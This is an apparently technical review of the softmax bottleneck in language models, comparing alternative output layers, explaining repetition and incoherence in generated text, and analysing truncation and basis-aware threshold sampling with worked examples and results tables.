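Sigsoftmax adds no parameters, and its gains were small. Averaged over ten training runs, perplexity fell from 57.0 to 56.6 on Penn Treebank and from 64.7 to 64.2 on WikiText-2. The Penn Treebank difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain on Penn Treebank was larger, from 50.5 to 49.2, when the models kept updating their weights during testing.

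*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* replaces this fixed function with a learned increasing function f, so that pᵢ is proportional to exp(f(ℓᵢ)). In the paper's language models, f has a learned positive slope on each of 100,000 equal pieces of an interval. The table gives training times per pass through the data and test perplexities without fine-tuning. The mixture's perplexity on WikiText-2 is the figure published by Yang and colleagues.

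| Output layer | Penn Treebank | Seconds | WikiText-2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 58.37 | 60 | 65.22 | 120 |
| Learned function | 57.25 | 70 | 64.86 | 150 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | 150 | 63.33 | 550 |

The learned function added little computation but recovered only part of the mixture's gain. In this table, the mixture takes 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as an ordinary softmax, although the paper describes it as requiring several orders of magnitude more computation.

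The same paper examines how much cross-entropy the ordinary softmax loses. It proves that for a fixed W, the lowest cross-entropy a model can reach for p\* equals the highest entropy of any distribution that gives the same average row of W as p\*. Entropy is the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself, and is highest when the distribution is uniform. In the toy model, the average weight under (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is 0.51. The highest-entropy distribution with this average is (0.331, 0.319, 0.350), which is the best approximation found in the first section. With a hidden size of one, the model can match one average, and each additional independent column of W lets it match another.

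To test the output layer separately from the rest of the network, the paper also fitted 100,000 random distributions, each with its own freely chosen hidden state. In most settings, the learned function had a lower cross-entropy than the softmax or the mixture. It also matched the true most likely token, or mode, more often. The advantage was largest with few dimensions and many tokens, although mode matching remained poor there.

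An increasing function cannot change the order of the logits, so for any given W, the same tokens can rank first with or without it. The better mode matching must therefore come from different values of W and the hidden states. The random distributions share no structure, unlike those of a language. This may explain why the learned function beat the mixture on them but not on real text.

The preserved order also limits what such functions can express. In the toy model, tokens 2 and 3 have equal logits only at h = 0, where all three tokens have equal probabilities, so no increasing function can produce (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) with that W. For the king and the woman, at least one of "queen" and "man" must be at least as likely as the less likely of the two correct words. If the correct words are equally likely, each can have a probability of at most 1/3, compared with 1/4 under softmax.

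### Rank and performance

All these layers raise the rank of the log-probability matrix, and all improved perplexity to some extent. Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, tested whether the higher rank caused the improvement, using a family of output functions that generalises sigsoftmax and produces many different ranks. They found only a fairly weak correlation between rank and performance, and high rank was neither necessary nor sufficient for better test perplexity.

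The earlier papers already contained signs of this. Yang and colleagues varied the number of softmaxes on Penn Treebank and interpreted the results as strong support for their theory. Their numbers look less convincing next to those for the two low-rank layers:

| Output layer | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 58.95 |
| Averaged hidden states | 280 | 57.55 |
| Mixture of 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
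| Mixture of 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| Mixture of 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| Mixture of 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| Mixture of 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

A mixture of three softmaxes had 16 times the rank of a single softmax but almost the same perplexity. The model that averaged hidden states had the lowest rank of all, yet its perplexity was better than the mixture's. These models also differed in embedding size and number of parameters, so the results don't isolate the effect of rank.

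Kanai and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. On Penn Treebank, a function using only the sigmoid had a rank of 1,304 and a perplexity of 56.4, while sigsoftmax had a rank of 4,640 and a perplexity of 56.6. Another variant, which replaced the exponential with the larger of the logit and zero, had a rank of 8,243 but a perplexity above 1,000. Its gradients were numerically unstable, so its failure shows only that a high rank does not guarantee a low perplexity.

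Geometry suggests that the relationship should be weak, because rank measures the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the model's log-probability vectors, not how much of that space they fill. To prove that sigsoftmax exceeds the limit, Kanai and colleagues use a model with three tokens, a hidden size of one and the weights 1, 2 and 0. The model has only one number to vary, so its outputs form a curve. Sigsoftmax bends the curve enough to give the log-probabilities rank 3, the highest possible for three tokens, but the curve still misses almost every distribution over those tokens.

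The 2017 gains still stand, but Parthiban and colleagues' finding removes the main support for attributing them to rank. It also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that these gains are evidence that natural language has high rank. The comparison with averaged hidden states still suggests that mixing probabilities is useful in itself. Mixing may help because separate components can favour unrelated words, or because averaging predictions reduces their errors, as it does in ensembles of separate models.

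### Replacing rows with hash codes

*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) describes a transformer that replaces both the input embeddings and the output matrix. It uses hash functions, which turn any input into a seemingly random number, to assign each token a code made up of several numbers, such as 12, 40, 56. The main version uses four numbers per token, each from a range of about 16,000. Tokens can share individual numbers but not a whole code.

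To predict a token, the model first assigns probabilities to the possible values of the first number. It then uses these probabilities to adjust its hidden state before predicting the second number, and so on. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its four numbers, rescaled so that the probabilities of the actual tokens sum to one.

Xue and colleagues trained models with about 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary transformers. The table gives accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word.

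| Model | 100M | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.33 | 30.41 | 28.64 |
| Ordinary with extra layers | 19.64 | 30.66 | not trained |
| Three numbers per token | 16.40 | 35.78 | not trained |
| Four numbers per token | 18.79 | 35.34 | 37.26 |

At 1B, the three-number version has about as many parameters as the ordinary model and scores five points higher. The four-number version beats an ordinary model with extra layers on eight of ten tests, but at 100M, adding layers to an ordinary model works better on LAMBADA. The comparison at 3B is hard to interpret because the ordinary model does worse on LAMBADA than it does at 1B and barely improves elsewhere, which suggests a problem with the baseline. Each result comes from a single training run.

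Xue and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to easing the softmax bottleneck. They argue that using H numbers raises the limit on rank from d to as much as H × d. For the four-number 1B model, whose parameter count implies a hidden size of 2,048, H × d would be 8,192. They did not measure any model's rank.

The architecture imposes a much lower limit on the rank of the logits, about 2,240, which is only 9 per cent above the limit for an ordinary head. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, a token's log-probability is the sum of four dot products, one for each number in its code. The first dot product uses h, and each later one uses the previous state plus a correction. Each correction is a weighted sum of its own set of 64 learned vectors, which are the same in every context. The logits therefore depend linearly on the 2,048 components of h and the 3 × 64 = 192 correction weights.

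A higher rank therefore probably does not explain the improvement. The new input embeddings could explain it, as could parameter sharing, which lets rare tokens benefit from training on common ones. Testing this would require a model with the new input layer and an ordinary output matrix.

### Adding a path for copying

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, October 2026) keeps the ordinary output head and adds a second one that can copy a token from the context. Copying is often possible because about 60 per cent of the tokens in the training text had already appeared within the same 4,000-token window.

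The second head compares the current hidden state with those at earlier positions, much as attention does, and turns the scores into a distribution over positions. Adding up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token gives a distribution over tokens, p_copy. The final output is

p = (1 − λ) p_head + λ p_copy

where the model chooses λ for each prediction. An extra row in W gives the probability of copying, and the second head can still decline if it finds nothing suitable.

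Adding a copying head makes the output distribution a mixture, so the rank limit no longer holds for the whole vocabulary. If a sentence has mentioned a king and a woman, the copying head can give "king" and "woman" half of its probability each and give "queen" and "man" none. Tokens that do not appear in the context have a copying probability, p_copy, of zero, so their log-probabilities relative to one another are still restricted as they are in an ordinary softmax.

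Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copying head, using the same data and settings. With full attention, the larger models with the copying head reached the final loss of those without it in four-fifths of the training time. Their average score on seven benchmarks rose from 62.45 to 63.06. LAMBADA, where the answer often appears earlier in the passage, showed the largest gain, from 44.46 to 46.92. After fine-tuning on instructions, the average on five mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests rose from 24.2 to 26.4. At this size, the copying head added about 3 per cent to the computation.

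The gains were larger in models whose attention covered only the last 256 tokens. Their fine-tuned average rose from 18.9 to 24.0. The copying head also gave these models access to text outside their attention window, so the larger gains are not evidence about the softmax bottleneck.

The full-attention models are a fairer test, since they could already attend to the whole context. They improved even on tokens that they almost never copied, so the benefit reached the rest of the network. That fits Godey and Artzi's view that the second head sends back a better training signal, but the copying path may instead free parts of the network for other work. In a test with repeated random sequences, ordinary models used 13 to 15 attention heads for copying, whereas the new models used 4.

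In the smallest models, a copying head that compared 64-dimensional vectors worked about as well as one that used 2,048 dimensions, which is evidence against the idea that the output layer needed many more dimensions. Older ways of combining copying with a softmax also performed nearly as well as the new design. The improvement from copying is well supported, with gains at least 15 times the variation between repeated runs of the smallest model, but it is still uncertain how much of it comes from relieving the bottleneck.

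### Why the single linear head remains standard

The most obvious reason for keeping the ordinary head is that it takes less computation and memory. For Olmo 3 7B, multiplying h by W takes about 0.4 billion multiplications per token. A mixture of 15 softmaxes would add nearly 6 billion, almost as many as the rest of the network performs. Storing the logits for 8,192 positions at once in 32-bit numbers would take about 49 gigabytes instead of 3.3. The ordinary head is also convenient. As Kanai and colleagues note, its gradient is simple and numerically stable, and the largest logit identifies the most likely token without computing the softmax. A mixture requires normalising every component before comparing tokens.

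Mixtures also probably help less now than they did in 2017. The 2017 mixtures improved on a recurrent model with an output dimension of 400, about a tenth of the hidden size of a typical 7-billion-parameter model today. In the training experiments of the previous section, widening the head from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions barely changed benchmark scores. Basri and Jacobs' result also suggests that a large model has enough dimensions for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi say the practical importance of the rank limit is debated.

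Copying heads fell out of favour for a different reason. *Copy-Paste Language Models* says that researchers came to see them as redundant once transformers could use attention to retrieve any earlier token. The paper's results challenge that assumption, at least for models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

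## Text degeneration and why truncation sampling works

Most systems keep the single softmax layer and deal with its doubtful probabilities during decoding, when they choose each token. Different decoding methods can produce very different text from the same model's probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) illustrates two ways decoding can fail, using GPT-2 Large's continuations of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for a continuation with a high total probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Sampling from the full distribution produced a muddled passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

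### Repetition and incoherence

Holtzman and colleagues then generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They computed the perplexities with GPT-2 itself, so a low value means the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in the text.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
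|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

A perplexity of 1.50 means that the chosen tokens had a geometric mean probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for human text. People rarely write the most predictable word many times in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious. They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more likely.

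Unrestricted sampling has the opposite problem, producing text that is less predictable than human writing. A perfect model's samples would follow the same distribution as human text and so have the same perplexity, but the perplexity of GPT-2's samples was nearly twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually unlikely but together receive too much probability. If nonsensical tokens have even 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one, which then becomes part of the context for every later prediction.

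Loops are still common in some newer models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76 per cent of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37 per cent. Several instruction-tuned models that don't produce long reasoning looped little.

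Developers still warn about the problem. Alibaba's Qwen team tells users of Qwen3's reasoning mode not to use greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetitions. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, temperatures below the default of 1.0 may cause looping. In an unverified forum report titled *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user describes loops in 3 to 5 per cent of responses to logic and coding problems. In the user's example, the model checked one integer after another until it ran out of tokens.

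### Four ways to cut off the tail

Truncation sampling sets some probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. The methods differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Epsilon sampling keeps every token with a probability above a fixed number ε.
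- Eta sampling keeps every token with a probability above η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−H)), where H is the entropy of the distribution.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) introduced the last two. The factor exp(−H) is each token's probability in a uniform distribution with the same entropy, so eta sampling lowers its threshold when many tokens are plausible.

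Suppose a model has six tokens and, after "The soup was too", gives "hot" a probability of 0.40, "salty" 0.25, "cold" 0.15, "thick" 0.10, "thin" 0.06 and "tomorrow" 0.04. The entropy is 1.53, so exp(−H) is 0.218. With ε = 0.12, the eta threshold is √ε × exp(−H) = 0.346 × 0.218 = 0.075.

| Method | Tokens kept | New probability of "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | hot, salty | 0.615 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.12 | hot, salty, cold | 0.500 |
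| Eta, ε = 0.12 | hot, salty, cold, thick | 0.444 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | hot, salty, cold, thick, thin | 0.417 |

With a real vocabulary, ε is much smaller. For GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues chose an ε of 0.0003 or 0.0009 for epsilon sampling and a p between 0.89 and 0.95 for nucleus sampling.

The differences are largest for very peaked and very flat distributions. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald", so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 allows only "Trump" to follow. After "The", nucleus sampling allows more than 10,000 continuations, whereas epsilon sampling with ε = 0.0009 can allow at most 1,111, because the probabilities of any more would add up to more than one. Eta sampling handles both cases, and human judges preferred its long documents to those from nucleus sampling by 53 to 40 per cent. The two methods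 scored similarly in an automatic comparison with human text.

There is less direct evidence of incoherence in current models than of looping, partly because the recommended settings often remove the tail. The Qwen team recommends p = 0.95 and k = 20 for Qwen3's reasoning mode. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the forum user PhilippeEiffel quotes the same values from the Qwen3.6 model card, along with a penalty on tokens that have already appeared. According to the developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k setting.

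### The model as a smoothed distribution

Hewitt and colleagues explain the tail by treating the model's distribution p as a mixture:

p = λp\* + (1 − λ)q

Here p\* is the true distribution, q is close to uniform, and λ is close to one. Older language models contained such a mixture by design. A 5-gram model predicts a word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text, and engineers smooth it by adding a little probability for every other word so that unseen combinations don't get zero. When Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a smoothed 5-gram model, the text turned into nonsense soon after the first word from outside the counts. That word created a history the model had never seen, so the model could only sample from the smoothing distribution.

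Neural models have no such explicit term, but training pushes them toward similar behaviour. The loss on an observed token is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Reserving 1 per cent of the probability for unexpected tokens adds only about 0.01 to the loss on the other tokens. Large models are often trained on each text only once, so they must always leave some probability for the unexpected tokens in new text.

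The fact that softmax cannot output an exact zero is a less convincing cause of the heavy tail. If 50,000 tokens all have logits 20 below the most likely token's, their combined probability is only about 0.0001. A heavy tail requires the model to give unlikely tokens higher logits than that.

In the soup example, suppose that "tomorrow" has a true probability of zero and that q is uniform. The 0.04 assigned to "tomorrow" then comes entirely from smoothing, which must add 0.04 to every token, so λ is 0.76. Subtracting 0.04 from each probability and dividing by 0.76 recovers the true distribution: 0.474, 0.276, 0.145, 0.079, 0.026 and 0. Nucleus sampling recovers the support of this distribution by removing "tomorrow", but it doesn't recover the probabilities. For example, it gives "thin" a probability of 0.0625, more than twice the true value of 0.026.

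On this account, a low threshold is enough for a large vocabulary. With λ = 0.8 and 50,257 tokens, uniform smoothing gives each token a probability of 0.000004, so any token well above that must be in the true support. The thresholds that work best for GPT-2 are about a hundred times higher, which suggests that the unwanted probability isn't spread evenly.

The justification for eta sampling also depends on the assumption that smoothing is weaker when the true distribution has high entropy. Hewitt and colleagues say this is probably their most tenuous assumption. They defend it partly by arguing that contexts such as "The" have many possible continuations because the training data contain many examples of these contexts.

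### The threshold theorem

Finlayson and colleagues prove a bound that holds for any shape of smoothing. If the model underestimates no token's log-probability by more than δ (log p\*ᵢ − log pᵢ ≤ δ for every token i), then it overestimates no token's probability by more than 1 − exp(−δ).

The proof relies on the fact that any extra probability for one token must come from the others. The assumption means that every token keeps at least a fraction exp(−δ) of its true probability:

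pⱼ ≥ exp(−δ) p\*ⱼ

Adding this up over all tokens except i gives

1 − pᵢ ≥ exp(−δ)(1 − p\*ᵢ)

and rearranging gives

pᵢ − p\*ᵢ ≤ (1 − exp(−δ))(1 − p\*ᵢ) ≤ 1 − exp(−δ)

If token i is outside the true support, p\*ᵢ is zero, so pᵢ is at most 1 − exp(−δ). Sampling only tokens whose probability is above a threshold of at least 1 − exp(−δ) therefore never produces a token outside the true support.

In the soup example, the model underestimates the log-probability of "hot" the most, giving it a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.474. The guaranteed threshold is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.474 = 0.156. This removes "tomorrow", but also the good continuations "cold", "thick" and "thin". A threshold of 0.04 would have been enough.

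The theorem must cover a worse case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to a single token. If the five sensible words each had 96 per cent of their true probability and "tomorrow" had the rest, the probability of "tomorrow" would equal the bound, so no lower threshold is safe for every model with the same δ.

### How accurate the model must be

The guarantee holds for a threshold τ only if the model gives every token at least a fraction 1 − τ of its true probability. For τ = 0.05, the model cannot underestimate any token's probability by more than 5 per cent, even for the rarest tokens, about which training provides almost no evidence. For the values of ε that Finlayson and colleagues used with GPT-2, the limit is 0.09 or 0.03 per cent. Nucleus sampling can require even greater accuracy. If it keeps 10,000 tokens, the least likely of them has a probability of at most 0.0001, so the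 guarantee would require that the model underestimate no token's probability by more than 0.01 per cent. No one has shown that a language model is anywhere near this accurate.

The repeating language from the section on the rank theorem shows how conservative the guarantee is. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, the model with random rows had almost perfect cross-entropy. But the logits of the unlikely tokens had a standard deviation of 0.2, and the lowest of so many logits is typically more than four standard deviations below the mean. This makes δ about 0.9 and the guaranteed threshold about 0.6, while the model's largest actual overestimate is only about three in a million. One badly underestimated rare token is enough to make δ large, even though correcting it would move almost no probability.

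We can't measure δ directly without the true distribution, but we can bound it using the model alone. True probabilities never exceed one, so the model can't underestimate any log-probability by more than −log p_min, where p_min is the smallest probability in the model's distribution. Setting δ to this limit gives a threshold of 1 − p_min. No token can exceed this threshold, because every other token has a probability of at least p_min, so the assumption-free version of the theorem rejects the entire vocabulary.

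Even a threshold of 0.05 is too high for many ordinary contexts. GPT-2 XL assigns "David", its most likely continuation of "My name is", a probability of 0.011. A sampler with that threshold would either reject every name or fall back on greedy decoding and always choose "David".

The guarantee also concerns only whether a token's true probability is zero. If the true distribution is the one behind internet text, which contains misprints and garbled pages, very few tokens may be impossible. The same proof gives a more useful result for likely tokens. If τ = 1 − exp(−δ), a token's true probability is at least (pᵢ − τ)/(1 − τ). With τ = 0.05, a token to which the model gives 0.40 has a true probability of at least 0.368. For a token just above the threshold, this lower bound is close to zero, so the theorem doesn't show that the token is a sensible choice.

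I think the theorem explains why a threshold is a reasonable rule, but not why thresholds of around 0.001 work. Finlayson and colleagues chose these values by comparing generated text with human text, much as earlier researchers had.

### Whether the bottleneck causes the tail errors

The proof uses only the fact that the model's probabilities sum to one, so it would also hold for a model with no bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues hypothesize that the low rank of the output causes errors in log-probabilities, and that models generate good text anyway because truncation removes most of the resulting bad tokens. They acknowledge that the errors probably have many sources. The low-rank error bound can't connect the bottleneck to the theorem, because it gives a minimum for the total squared error, while the theorem requires a maximum for each underestimate.

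As further evidence, Finlayson and colleagues report that truncation raises the rank of GPT-2 XL's log-probabilities far above its hidden size of 1,600. This evidence is weak, because removing a different set of tokens in each context raises the rank of almost any such matrix, whether or not the removed tokens were errors. Their more direct evidence comes from a sampling method that uses W to decide which tokens to reject.

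There is a better theoretical reason to expect the bottleneck to add unwanted probability. Of all distributions with the same average row of W as the true distribution, the best one a model can produce has the highest entropy (see the comparison of output layers). The true distribution is also in this set, so if the network finds the best hidden state, the bottleneck can make the output's entropy higher than the true distribution's but never lower.

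However, the added probability can also go to words outside the tail. In the example of the king and the woman, the bottleneck gives "queen" and "man" the same probability as the two correct words, so no threshold can remove the wrong words without also removing the correct ones.

In large models, the bottleneck may also affect the most likely tokens too little to make the tail heavier. If such models can get those tokens' probabilities right, as Basri and Jacobs' result suggests, the bottleneck can only divide the remaining probability badly, giving nonsensical tokens some of what belongs to rare but sensible ones. That could make samples incoherent, but it wouldn't give the tail as a whole too much probability. Hedging is a simpler explanation for that excess, which Holtzman and colleagues describe.

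### Other causes of repetition

The bottleneck is a less natural explanation for repetition, since loops usually involve very confident predictions and the bottleneck tends to flatten distributions. Truncation doesn't reliably prevent loops. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times and let GPT-2 Large continue. The model kept repeating in 47 per cent of continuations with nucleus sampling, 26 per cent with eta sampling and 23 per cent with epsilon sampling. They suggest that nucleus sampling often removes every token except the one that continues the loop.

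Researchers have looked for the cause of repetition in both the training data and the network. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. More repetitive training text went with more repetitive output, and blocking attention to repeated words during training supported a causal link. For causes in the network, *Circular Reasoning* (2026) mentions individual neurons that promote repetition, as well as induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

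Vera Zúñiga compared four small models trained on the same collection of text. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token given only the last two. The table gives the share of starts that ended with one token repeating forever.

| Model | Stuck on one token |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 160M | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 5.2% |
| RWKV-4, 169M | 0% |
| Mamba, 130M | 0% |

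All four models have a hidden size of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the rank limit is the same for each and can't explain the difference. However, the test counts only loops of a single token, and Vera Zúñiga notes that nine tokens of preceding text can change the result completely.

Pipis and colleagues produced loops in a controlled task by training transformers with about 85 million parameters to walk through a small graph towards a goal. In the training examples, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction, it was hard to learn which of five paths was correct. A model that can't distinguish the paths gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, so returning to the start, at 0.3, becomes the most likely step. Greedy decoding then returns to the start repeatedly, whereas a perfect model would move forward.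 The trained models often looped this way, but did so much less on a graph with shorter paths. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training, since the models had enough capacity to represent the right solution.

Altering the training examples alone also changed the looping. In a second version of the task, the correct behaviour was to try the five paths at random, but greedy decoding kept returning to the same one or two. These loops disappeared when the training walks slightly favoured paths not yet taken. In another test, replacing one example in a thousand with an endless loop was enough to make the models assign increasingly high probability to continuing any loop they had started.

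The output layer could in principle cause loops in the same way as the indistinguishable paths. Suppose that "king" and "woman" each have a true probability of 0.35 and that a third word, which would continue a loop, has 0.3. If the embeddings of "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form an exact parallelogram, the model's best approximation splits the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.175. The third word is then the most likely, so greedy decoding continues the loop. This kind of repetition starts from a distribution that is too flat, so sampling at a higher temperature would often escape the loop but would also choose "queen" or "man" more often.

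## Sampling that uses the output matrix

A probability threshold cannot reject a nonsensical token without also rejecting every less likely token. Finlayson and colleagues proposed basis-aware threshold (BAT) sampling, which does not have this limitation. It uses W to identify tokens that might have nonzero probability only because of the softmax bottleneck, and rejects them even if they are fairly likely. The name refers to the columns of W, which form a basis for the logits the model can produce.

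### Matching the average row

The method starts from a property of the best hidden state. When token t comes next, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is Wᵀp − wₜ (see the training experiments), where Wᵀp is the average of the rows weighted by the model's probabilities. Averaged over the true distribution p\*, this gradient is Wᵀp − Wᵀp\*. It is zero at the best hidden state, so

Wᵀp = Wᵀp\*

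A perfectly trained model may get individual probabilities wrong, but its distribution p gives the same probability-weighted average of the rows of W as the true distribution p\*. So p\* is one of the distributions q that satisfy Wᵀq = Wᵀp. The basis-aware theorem follows from this. If none of these distributions has qᵢ = 0, then token i is in the true support.

Without further assumptions, the set of candidates can't be any smaller. The cross-entropy is convex in h, so a zero gradient guarantees a minimum. A perfectly trained model would therefore output the same p whichever distribution in the set were the true one.

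A distribution without token i exists exactly when the average row lies in the convex hull of the other tokens' rows. A token whose row is inside that hull cannot pass the test. With tens of thousands of rows in about a thousand dimensions, the average row will often lie inside the hull even after removing a row at its edge, so the theorem alone may confirm very few tokens.

### The linear programme

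To confirm more tokens, BAT adds the assumption of the threshold theorem, that the model underestimates no log-probability by more than δ. Every true probability is then at most exp(δ) times the model's. To test token i, BAT looks for a distribution q that satisfies

- qᵢ = 0
- Σⱼ qⱼ = 1
- 0 ≤ qⱼ ≤ exp(δ) pⱼ for every token j
- Wᵀq = Wᵀp

These conditions are all linear, so linear programming can determine whether such a q exists. The sampler draws a token from p and runs this test. If no such q exists, it accepts the token. Otherwise it rejects the token and draws again.

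Without the last condition, the test is ordinary threshold sampling with a threshold of 1 − exp(−δ). The condition on W can only rule out alternatives, so for the same δ, BAT accepts every token that threshold sampling accepts, and possibly others. δ can be computed from an existing sampler's threshold τ using exp(δ) = 1/(1 − τ). Finlayson and colleagues call the versions based on epsilon and eta sampling BA-ε and BA-η.

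### Rejecting the likelier token

In the three-token model at h = 1, the probabilities are 0.340, 0.399 and 0.262, and the average weight is 0.5457. If exp(δ) is 2, no true probability can exceed twice the model's, so the upper limits are 0.679, 0.797 and 0.524.

| Token removed | Probability | Distribution with the same average weight | Within the limits? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0, 0.609, 0.391 | Yes | Reject |
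| 2 | 0.399 | 0.983, 0, 0.017 | No | Accept |
| 3 | 0.262 | None | – | Accept |

The sampler can remove token 1 because its weight lies between the other two weights. Giving 13/21 of its probability to token 2 and 8/21 to token 3 leaves the average weight unchanged. If the true probabilities were 0, 0.609 and 0.391, a perfectly trained model would still give token 1 a probability of 0.340.

Token 3 can't be removed because the other two tokens have weights of 0.55 and 0.71, and no average of these is as low as 0.5457. Removing token 2 would require token 1 to have a probability of 0.983, which is above its limit of 0.679.

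No single threshold gives this result, since any threshold that removes token 1 at 0.340 also removes token 3 at 0.262. With exp(δ) = 2, the ordinary threshold is 0.5, which would reject all three tokens.

BAT can reject a valid token. The model's own distribution is also a candidate for the true distribution, and if it is correct, BAT discards a token that should appear a third of the time.

BAT accepts all three tokens if exp(δ) is below about 1.53, and only token 3 if it is above about 2.90. Finlayson and colleagues describe a large δ as making BAT more like greedy decoding, but here a large δ leaves only the least likely token.

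### Making the programme small enough

For GPT-2 XL, the full programme has 50,257 unknowns and about 102,000 equations and limits. None of the open-source solvers that Finlayson and colleagues tried could solve it reliably, and a commercial solver took about a minute for a single token.

They reduced the programme by replacing W with a much narrower matrix that keeps only the directions in vocabulary space with the largest singular values, typically 20. This leaves 20 equations instead of one for each hidden dimension. Every q that satisfies the full set of equations also satisfies the reduced set, so the smaller programme rejects every token that the full programme rejects and may reject others.

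The reduced programme takes about a second. Tokens above the ordinary threshold need no test, and because the sampler mostly draws these, it runs the programme only about once in ten draws. This adds an average of about 0.1 seconds per token, or 20 seconds for a 200-token passage. A system that otherwise produced 50 tokens per second would slow to about eight.

Testing one token at a time also makes the full list of acceptable tokens very slow to compute. At a second each, checking GPT-2's whole vocabulary would take about 14 hours for a single context. Without the list, the sampler can't detect when every token would fail. In some contexts, under strict settings, BA-ε accepted no tokens. Ordinary threshold sampling can detect this immediately and choose the most likely token, whereas BAT would keep drawing. Limiting the attempts stops this, but Finlayson and colleagues report that it still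 takes a lot of computation and tends to produce worse text.

### Tokens after "Taylor"

Finlayson and colleagues tested BAT on all four sizes of GPT-2. To compare samplers fairly, they measured how often each one would reject the next token in human text. They used 10,000 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's training data, and set BAT to have the same rejection rate as the sampler they were comparing it with. Since BAT accepts more tokens at the same δ, matching the rejection rates gives it a higher underlying threshold.

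The table shows some of GPT-2 XL's possible continuations of "Taylor" at the beginning of a document.

| Next token | Probability | BA-η | Eta | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 0.43 | accept | accept | accept |
| Smith | 0.0025 | accept | accept | accept |
| Sw | 0.0022 | reject | accept | accept |
| will | 0.0019 | accept | accept | reject |
| Hanson | 0.0017 | accept | reject | reject |
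| Lee | 0.0012 | reject | reject | reject |
| Kits | 0.0011 | accept | reject | reject |
| Martin | 0.0011 | reject | reject | reject |

The fragment "Sw" probably has a relatively high probability because its row is similar to that of "Swift". BA-η rejects it but accepts the less likely "Hanson" and "Kits" (presumably the start of the actor Taylor Kitsch's surname). It also rejects "Lee" and "Martin", which are valid surnames.

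In another example, the text lists several capitals and ends with "The capital of Ghana is". GPT-2 gives the first part of "Accra" a probability of 0.99, and the three threshold methods allow nothing else. BA-η also accepts "Ab", "Kum" and "Ghana", each of which would probably lead to a wrong answer.

### Automatic scores and human judgements

For the main comparison, Finlayson and colleagues used each method to continue 5,000 passages of 35 tokens from OpenWebText. They scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human texts. With settings tuned for the best score, no method was consistently best across model sizes. BA-η scored higher than eta sampling in the two larger models and had the highest score of any method in GPT-2 Large, but BAT methods sometimes scored worse than the ordinary versions. The researchers dropped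 a BAT version of nucleus sampling because it did very badly in early tests.

BA-η had a clearer advantage at stricter settings, where only a few tokens remain and the output has low entropy:

| GPT-2 size | Eta | BA-η | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 | 1.8 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 | 2.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 | 2.5 |

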